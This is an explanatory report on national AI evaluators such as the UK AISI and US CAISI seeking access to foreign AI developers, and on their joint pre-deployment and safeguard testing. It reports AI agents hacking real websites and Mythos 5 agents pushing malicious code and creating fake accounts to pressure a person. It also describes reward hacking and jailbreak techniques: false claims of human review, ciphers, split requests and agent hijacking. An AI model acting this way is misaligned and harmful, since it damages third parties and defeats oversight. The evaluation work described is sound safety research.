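# Placing national AI evaluators inside developers in another country

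## What does it mean to place a state's AI evaluators inside a foreign developer?

A national AI evaluator is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in their safeguards. Britain announced one of the first in November 2023, and the United States, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies. The companies that build the most capable models are in the United States and, in smaller numbers, China, so most of these states must seek access from a foreign company if they want to assess such a model themselves. Placement is the most demanding way to do this. One state, the sending state, stations its evaluators at a developer's premises in another, the host state, for weeks or longer.

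Suppose an official in London wants to examine a new model that a company in San Francisco is still training. She has reason not to wait for the release, because a model can do harm in another country before any customer can use it. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The official can ask the company for access, but how much she gets depends on the company, the American government and British law.

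### The evaluating bodies and the developers

An evaluator whom Britain placed inside a foreign developer would work for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government. AISI studies cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million of government backing. The government promised another £120 million in October. AISI has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models.

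The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It also works through voluntary agreements with developers. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that CAISI has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's, and has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

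The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. That law empowers the Commission to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines, so the AI Office has legal powers over developers that AISI and CAISI lack. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises governments, helps coordinate responses to incidents and prepares certification schemes, but it has no power to inspect AI developers.

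OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google and Meta elsewhere in California. Britain "is not home to any major AI developers", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, although Google's DeepMind unit has its head office in London. China's developers include DeepSeek and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Both publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

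### The levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) is the source of much of the vocabulary for access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends a model inputs and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the evaluator the whole model, including its weights and its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. For the official in London, these categories become six practical levels.

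With the public model, she has the same access as any customer and can test whether a determined user could get past the safeguards of a product already on sale. AISI's red team, staff who act as attackers, used an algorithm to send one chatbot thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of testing a public product. Safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, query caps can leave too few results for sound statistics, and evaluators discover any dangerous ability only after release.

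Pre-deployment access removes the delay. The official connects to the developer's servers before the release and can ask whether the company ought to release the model at all. How well she can answer depends heavily on how much time she has. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary companion to the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues write that in one to three weeks, evaluators can use existing methods to find obvious faults but usually lack the time to design new tests or re-run failed ones.

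If the model fails to explain how to prepare a pathogen, the official still cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards prevented it from answering. To find out, she needs a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, with the separate filters on its inputs and outputs switched off. The difference matters because safeguards can fail. Casper and colleagues point to experiments in which a little further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. Charnock and colleagues classify access to a helpful-only model as black-box access, since the evaluator still sees only outputs, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the outside-the-box resources.

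Weights, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and training records let the official study how a behaviour arose, including whether training rewarded deception. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grading program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the task is to repair software and the grader checks only whether the model says at the end that the repair works. A false statement then scores as well as a true one, and training reinforces both. The official might catch the finished model lying by questioning it, but she could not tell whether the grader had encouraged the lie or whether the developer had corrected the grader halfway through training. The scored attempts would show her both, and the checkpoints would show when the lying began.

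Brundage and colleagues find that developers rarely, if ever, give evaluators training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how they trained their models. Open-weight models are a partial exception. An official in London can download DeepSeek's weights without asking anyone, but she still lacks the records of how DeepSeek trained them.

A supervised room on the developer's site addresses a problem with remote access to model weights. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces through which an evaluator could run her own analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some outputs, however, would let her reconstruct the weights, so a developer has reason to refuse those analyses over a network. In a room from which she cannot carry files, she could run them too, and search the model's internals without restriction for a backdoor, a concealed trigger for harmful behaviour.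 *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement for a company's most sensitive technical material, a "clean room" with limits on time and queries and monitoring of each session.

An official placed long-term with access to staff can also examine the developer's decisions. She could ask which engineers read a warning, whether they changed the model in response, and whether the managers who approved the release knew of it. She could also test later versions of the model and ask the engineers what they changed. Charnock and colleagues note that even within 20 business days, a model may change so much that the developer releases a different version from the one evaluators tested.

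### Visit, liaison and placement

An evaluator's physical presence at a developer is separate from her depth of access to its models. An official who spent a year in a San Francisco office with access to only the public chatbot would learn little that she could not learn in London, while a remote evaluator with a good research interface might study a model's activations. Visits, placements and liaison work differ in the length and purpose of the stay.

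A visit lasts days and serves a fixed purpose. For example, OpenAI's agents breached the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

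A liaison officer may stay for years, but the job is to pass on test results, explain each side's methods and arrange meetings, with no power to inspect or command. Placement combines a liaison officer's long stay with a visitor's examining work. It is a governmental form of embedded evaluation, in which an outside assessor works within a developer and sees its internal records, systems or staff. Private firms can also supply embedded evaluators, and Anthropic announced such a partnership with the consultancy Accenture in September 2026.

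### The research case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can reveal a fault in a model but cannot, without further assumptions, guarantee that it has none. Internal analysis can provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an evaluator with black-box access can test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user, by looking for cases in which the model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With white-box access, she can also test whether the model's internal representations distinguish the two groups. If they do not, she has stronger grounds to expect that the model will not pander in this way. Records from outside the model also help her trace a fault to the data or decision that caused it.

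In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) give more weight to black-box access, which they treat as the necessary minimum. It works on any kind of model, its results show how the system behaves in practice, and it carries fewer risks than deeper access. They do not settle when an auditor needs deeper access.

Goyal and colleagues studied that question experimentally. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied how much of the audited model each probe had access to, how many queries it received and the probe's size. They scored the two yes-or-no tasks by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

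In the first task, the probes estimated how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people. More queries and larger probes improved the estimates, while deeper access made little difference, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. The second task was to detect a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. Probes given only the model's final prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when they also had access to the raw number behind the prediction, by 0.06 with the last internal layer and by 0.05 with the first. This detection result is the most relevant of the three to an official who must rely on what a foreign company chooses to show her, though it comes from toy classifiers with five inputs.

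The third task, which used four open-weight language models, was to judge whether a given reply was a lie. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Probes reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. Even with full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds.

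These findings narrow the case for placement. Evaluators can receive a single layer of activations through a remote interface, so the lie-detection result supports better remote access more than it supports placement. But Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training records or staff, which are the strongest reasons for placement. The closest evidence they cite is an "auditing game", in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and had teams look for it. A team with the weights and the training data found the objective, and the team with only an interface did not. Since the successful team had both the weights and the data, we cannot tell from the game how much the data contributed.

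Deeper access also has drawbacks for the developer. It can expose trade secrets and weak points in the safeguards, evaluators who work with several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and staff have to supervise them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the larger risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. But they concede that without an external legal structure, a company may have less control over an auditor than over its own staff. It has even less control over a foreign official, because she answers to her own government.

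### Three permissions

An official who tests a public product needs only to accept its terms of use. To be placed inside a foreign developer, she needs permission from both the developer and the host state, as well as authority under her own state's law.

The developer decides whether a foreign evaluator enters the building and what she sees there. Britain's AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements, and the government has so far relied on persuasion. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The EU AI Office is in a stronger legal position, because the AI Act applies to models on the EU market wherever their provider is established. It can demand documents from an American company, but that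 power does not give it a right to station staff in the company's offices.

Even if an American developer invites foreign evaluators, the US government decides who receives a visa, which technology needs an export licence and what foreign officials may do on American soil. Its requests already affect remote testing. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from foreign partners until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

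British law determines what the official may do abroad and what she may promise. The developer will want her to sign a confidentiality agreement, while her own government may want to know what she finds. AISI works with Britain's national security agencies and shares some of its research only with certain agencies and companies. An American developer could reasonably ask whether British intelligence would learn of a flaw she found in its model before the company had fixed it. Someone could also request her notes under freedom of information law, although it has exemptions for confidential information and commercial interests. And if she discovered that the model could disable a hospital network in Britain, her promise of confidentiality might conflict with her duties at home. Her government would have to decide which obligation prevails before she signed the agreement.

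## What access do national evaluators have to foreign developers today?

National evaluators now test foreign companies' models mainly by agreement with the companies. No state is publicly known to have stationed evaluators inside a developer in another country. Britain's AISI has the best-documented access, but in September 2026 the American government put even that access in doubt.

### AISI's voluntary agreements

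Each developer decides what to give AISI and when. In May 2024 Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* cited a Politico report that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access they had agreed to. By November 2024 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with the institute on tests of their most advanced models, according to AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, though some may already have been on sale.

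Companies have a practical reason to cooperate. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now Britain's AI minister, told Parliament in a written answer that AISI had found many vulnerabilities, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Cooperating also poses little risk to a developer's reputation, because AISI never declares a model safe or unsafe and keeps sensitive results out of its publications.

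The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in 2024 that AISI could neither stop the release of an unsafe model nor attach conditions to it. According to Computer Weekly, the research body argued that testing means little unless the law requires approval before a model goes on the market. That goes too far, since companies have fixed faults that AISI found even though no law required such approval. But the objection holds for a company that ignores the findings or refuses to share its model. In November 2024 AISI wrote that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) still described AISI as relying on the goodwill of developers.

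Outsiders cannot easily check how much access AISI has. Narayan answered a January 2026 parliamentary question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their newest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. He said the government gives no "running commentary" on the models AISI receives, for commercial and security reasons, according to Parallel Parliament's record. The public therefore relies on AISI's publications, company announcements, press reports and occasional ministerial statements.

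### The San Francisco office

In May 2024, AISI also announced an office in San Francisco to be closer to the developers. Its *Fourth progress report* lists this among its achievements since February of that year. AISI planned to open the office over the summer and hire a research director and a technical team. According to Computer Weekly, it wanted to strengthen its ties with Anthropic, OpenAI and the American institute, and to recruit from the Bay Area.

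It is unclear whether the office opened or how many people have worked there. AISI's account of its first year, published six months after the announcement, does not mention the office. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists San Francisco among AISI's locations as "opened 2024" but cites no source.

Even a fully staffed office would not put evaluators inside a developer. The announcement described AISI's own premises and did not mention staff working at a developer. Officials based at the office could easily visit a nearby company and get to know its researchers, but they would still see only what the company chose to show them. The office would also provide little evidence about whether the United States would admit British evaluators for long stays, because AISI planned to recruit partly in California and may have hired people who needed no visa.

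### How AISI lost access to a model

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to about 40 partner organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, under Project Glasswing. The Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena reported in *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* that AISI received it too. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the debate.

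That same summer, the US government began to intervene in who could use such models. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

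By August the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, reportedly needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. That month Britain's Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to new models. The Financial Times reported the assessment, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary on the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika.

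On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations only, which left out AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release evaluations, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic declined to explain the decision to reporters, but its launch post said it was trying to coordinate with the US government on wider access for domestic and international partners. Some officials in London suspected that the US government had asked the company to exclude AISI, though Minval Politika notes that nobody had confirmed this.

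Parliament was meanwhile having trouble getting answers from AISI. On 7 September Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, De Zoete acknowledged that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model, The Indian Express reported. De Zoete said AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He said AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint.

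That claim is narrower than saying AISI has access to every important model. If AISI tests one company's leading model, it learns roughly what the whole industry can now do. But to learn whether another company's model has a particular weakness in its safeguards or behaves deceptively, AISI needs access to that model.

### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior administration official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (quoted in Mint). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg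 (carried by Business Standard).

By May 2026, the American government already had the means to test models first. Its evaluators had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The request may explain why AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1, but the evidence is circumstantial. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied, and Anthropic mentioned coordination with the government in its statement. But at almost the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. American testers may have finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release, or the White House may have made its request to OpenAI only later. The published accounts do not establish which happened.

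As worded, the request concerned the order of testing. A foreign evaluator could still have gone second, but going second can leave little time. Suppose a developer finishes a model four weeks before its planned release and American testers take three of those weeks. AISI then has one week, far short of the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. The developer could delay the release, but it would lose sales. It could also decline the White House's request, but that would risk angering a government that had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models three months earlier.

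A policy of this kind would be even harder to combine with placement. A British official working inside a San Francisco developer would see unfinished versions of a model during training, long before American testers finished any review. The US government would have to exempt her from the rule, have its own evaluators work beside her from the start, or keep her away from new models until the American review was over.

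On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request, so developers could again share unreleased models with AISI (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain would keep its early access. NDTV Profit reported that he had lobbied for the change and that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the agreement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

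Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two press reports, and the request may have come earlier. Either way, AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since the start of September.

Politico had described a request to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His announcement did not establish that either OpenAI or Anthropic had resumed sharing its models. AISI published tests of two OpenAI models in December, which is evidence that it still had access to that company's models. Its access to Anthropic's models is less certain. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic said it valued its work with AISI on model safety and security, but did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

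### What AISI can do with its access

AISI's recent work gives some idea of how deep its access goes. In August 2026 it caught agents running on Mythos 5 attempting an unauthorised attack. They submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press a human into approving it. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes AISI's subsequent investigation into why they did this.

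The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. They also rewrote the summary several times to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. When asked, the model agreed that the attack would be harmful and then continued with it.

To study this, AISI read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it generates while working towards an answer. This let the researchers compare the model's reasoning with its answers. They noticed that the model wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never gave a faulty argument that a target was real. AISI took this as a sign of a bias from training, though it would have needed the training records to trace the cause.

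The December tests used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which AISI had spent five months designing and securing. The models had to obtain the credentials of an administrator in the company's research division without being told how. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

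The models had their safeguards disabled for these runs, which gave AISI more access than a customer has. AISI built the test target itself, so it needed a connection to the models but no staff at OpenAI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute plans to run the same test on other companies' models. Those tests will depend on the companies' consent.

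The result is a limited guide to real attacks because the network had no human defenders, some standard Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI still regards its findings as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities, since better tools or a larger budget might have improved their performance.

Anthropic let METR, a private American evaluator, use internal data and documents to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, then removed confidential passages from METR's public report. In an exchange with Parliament in December, Byrne's committee asked for the full text. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf, saying the missing details could help other developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions make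 METR's work hard for others to verify.

Byrne replied the same day, arguing that a wish to keep the material from competitors was no reason to refuse it to a committee that would hold it in confidence. He gave the company until 11 December to provide a copy (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

The refusal does not show how Anthropic would treat a request from AISI, because the parliamentary committee's members are politicians without AISI's technical role or its history of confidential work with the company. It does suggest that Anthropic gives more weight to its trust in a particular recipient than to official status, because it showed the records to a private organisation it had chosen and withheld them from elected representatives of a friendly state.

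### How the EU obtained Mythos 5

The European Union took longer than Britain to get access to Mythos. After Anthropic previewed the model in April, the European Commission spent several weeks asking for access, and EU officials met Anthropic's leaders in San Francisco. In late May the company offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model, according to Kauno diena.

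That question arises because a model like Mythos would process details of EU networks if ENISA ran it on them to look for flaws. Anthropic might then learn about weaknesses in those networks, so ENISA also had information to protect.

The talks lasted more than three months. The parties disagreed over the type and scope of ENISA's access, and the American restrictions of June further complicated the talks. On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA had not received the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA already had GPT-6 Astra by then, about a week after OpenAI launched it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

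The evidence suggests that the EU succeeded through negotiation rather than by using the AI Act, which gives the Commission legal powers over developers that Britain lacks. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, attributed the result to "constructive engagement with Anthropic", and in May he had described the company's offer as the product of cooperation between the two. Neither Business Standard nor The New Indian Express reports a formal demand under the Act. The recipient was also ENISA rather than the AI Office, which supervises developers.

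The timing of access supports the same reading. The AI Act covers both OpenAI and Anthropic, yet ENISA had one company's model within about a week of launch and waited months for the other's. The difference more likely comes from the companies' own policies and the American restrictions on Mythos. Britain has no comparable law, but it tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, earlier than ENISA did. AISI had spent three years building relationships with these developers, and those relationships seem to have mattered more than legal power in getting early access.

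The Act may still have helped indirectly, because a company that expects the Commission to supervise it has a reason to stay on good terms with it. But there is no public sign that the Commission used its powers to get Mythos 5, so we cannot learn from this case what would happen if a developer refused a legal demand.

### States without AISI's access

Many other states can draw on AISI's methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which AISI has coordinated since December 2025. The network's ten members include Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, the United States and the EU, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The network works on the science of testing. A member that wants to test an unreleased American model still needs the developer's agreement, and AISI's experience suggests that it may also need the US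 government's goodwill.

Australia's experience in 2026 shows why such a state might want more access. An OpenAI agent hacked the government's health website in June, but Australian officials disclosed the breach only on 23 September, CNA reported. The agent broke in during testing, according to Mint, so early access to a finished model might have come too late to prevent the breach. To spot the danger in time, an Australian evaluator would have needed to follow those tests, or OpenAI's monitoring of them, as they ran. It is unclear from early reports whether Australia asked OpenAI for this kind of access.

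### Who works inside the developers

OpenAI lets outsiders examine its training, but those it has named are private organisations and do not include AISI. In November 2026 it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, their staff can use checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

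A government could have a confidential arrangement that nobody has reported. Britain does not confirm which models AISI receives, so the lack of an announcement is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for a more open body. But ministers have been keen to publicise AISI's early access to models, so they would probably also have announced an office inside a leading developer, which would be a larger achievement.

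Apollo's role gives Britain an indirect connection to OpenAI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count the firm as part of the British assurance industry that has grown around AISI, and they want the institute to help more such companies become trusted providers. British specialists might then work inside American developers without being officials of a foreign state. The British government would not necessarily learn what they saw, because Apollo's access comes from its agreement with OpenAI, and the firm could pass confidential findings to AISI only if that agreement allowed it.

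## What have national AI institutes done together across borders?

Governments have shared test methods and results more readily than they have shared evaluators. Most of the evidence comes from AISI and CAISI, which have tested the same American models since 2024, each under its own agreements with the developers. The two governments have also twice included staff exchanges in their plans.

### The US-UK memorandum of 2024

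On 1 April 2024 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety, according to the US Department of Commerce. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) states that the two countries' institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, collaborate on technical research, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

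Contracts with developers limit what the institutes can tell each other. If a developer gives AISI an unreleased model on condition that the results stay confidential, AISI cannot share those results with the US institute without the developer's permission.

The institutes also planned to "explore personnel exchanges". An exchange would not place evaluators inside developers, since a British evaluator would work in an American government office. She would still be closer to the developers than in London, because her new colleagues would be testing the developers' models.

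It is unclear whether any staff exchanges took place. The institutes, OpenAI and Anthropic all published accounts of the joint work in 2024 and 2025, and none mentions one. In September 2025 the two governments again listed staff exchanges among their aims, which could mean that none had begun or that they wanted to continue existing ones.

### The joint tests of 2024

Before Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Britain's AISI tested a near-final version and shared its results with the American institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage of Anthropic's model card that describes this. Two years later, the White House asked developers to let American authorities test first.

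That autumn both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their findings before its release on 22 October. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" of the model's abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development, and of its safeguards. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) called the testing "parallel", which is fair because each institute ran its own tests, although they helped each other with methods and interpretation.

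According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff first tried their tests on a practice set of tasks and looked for faults that might be limiting the model's performance. They corrected the prompts and test environments, then ran the full set. In many tests the model worked as an agent, and the evaluators could run these tests over a remote connection. Their software sent the model a task and a list of tools, ran the command it proposed on an isolated virtual computer, and returned the output so that the model could choose its next step.

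In December the institutes published a similar exercise on OpenAI's o1, this time without testing safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American institute with its cyber tests, while specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools, so both institutes adapted their software to help it recover from errors. They cautioned that a better-optimised version might score higher.

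The table compares each model with the best of the older models that the institutes tested alongside it.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: cyber tasks solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" cyber tasks solved | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: average improvement made to AI models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering success rate | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
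| UK: general reasoning success rate | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The o1 score on the British cyber tests comes from the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI, which puts o1 level with the best older model. NIST's summary gives 36%, which would put o1 ten points behind that model.

The American and British cyber tests gave different results for the same models. The upgraded Sonnet did slightly worse than the best older model on the American tasks but better on the British ones. The o1 model showed a clear gain on the American tasks but none on the British ones.

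This is partly because the institutes used different tasks. The American institute used 40 public challenges from hacking competitions. AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed. The table shows AISI's results for only one level of difficulty.

Chance also matters with so few tasks. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Sonnet's 32.5% on 40 tasks, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, far more than the 2.5 points, or one task, by which it trailed.

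The scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of tasks. The American institute gave o1 ten attempts at each challenge. The model solved 45% of the challenges at least once, but its average success rate per attempt was 35%. Two institutes using different scoring rules could therefore take identical runs and publish figures ten percentage points apart.

Both institutes could routinely get past the safeguards on the upgraded Sonnet. The American institute used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and AISI added private ones. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone because they used partly different attacks.

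A joint report can omit one institute's findings. AISI did not publish its own biology findings for either model, so the joint reports included only the American institute's. The American institute found that the upgraded Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of the institute's multiple-choice questions, but outperformed them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had access to specialised software.

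### Testing safeguards in 2025

By 2025 the institutes were attacking the companies' safeguards repeatedly over several months, while the companies fixed the flaws the institutes found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf, while AISI examined OpenAI's protections against biological misuse.

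CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on websites. At first the team thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which manipulates the agent into following an attacker's instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

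AISI began work in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, prototypes of new safeguards and internal policy guidance on biological misuse. AISI could read the chain of thought of the models that monitored conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off selected protections so AISI could test the remaining ones separately, and stopped its systems from banning AISI's accounts.

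The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its product settings, enforcement and monitoring in response. By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, but developing one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

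Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for both institutes. They received models with varying levels of protection, details of the safeguards' design and a list of known vulnerabilities. They also saw how Anthropic's classifiers, which filter harmful requests and answers, scored each attempt. Evaluators could therefore see at once whether rewriting a prompt had brought them closer to getting past the filters.

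The evaluators got past one early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into harmless-looking fragments. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. Anthropic kept in daily contact with the institutes during critical phases and concluded that long collaborations help outside teams find more complex flaws.

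Both companies had an interest in presenting these partnerships as successful, but AISI confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had received "non-public tooling and safeguard details". NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes CAISI's research as "completed in partnership with" AISI. The companies mainly describe their own dealings with each institute, so it is less clear what the institutes told each other.

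This work weakens the case for placing evaluators inside developers to test safeguards. British officials obtained internal documents, special versions of models and regular contact with engineers, and the companies mention no British staff stationed at their offices. But the work was about safeguards, and the stronger reason for placement is to study training and company decisions. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the institutes received training data, but neither company mentions any in its account.

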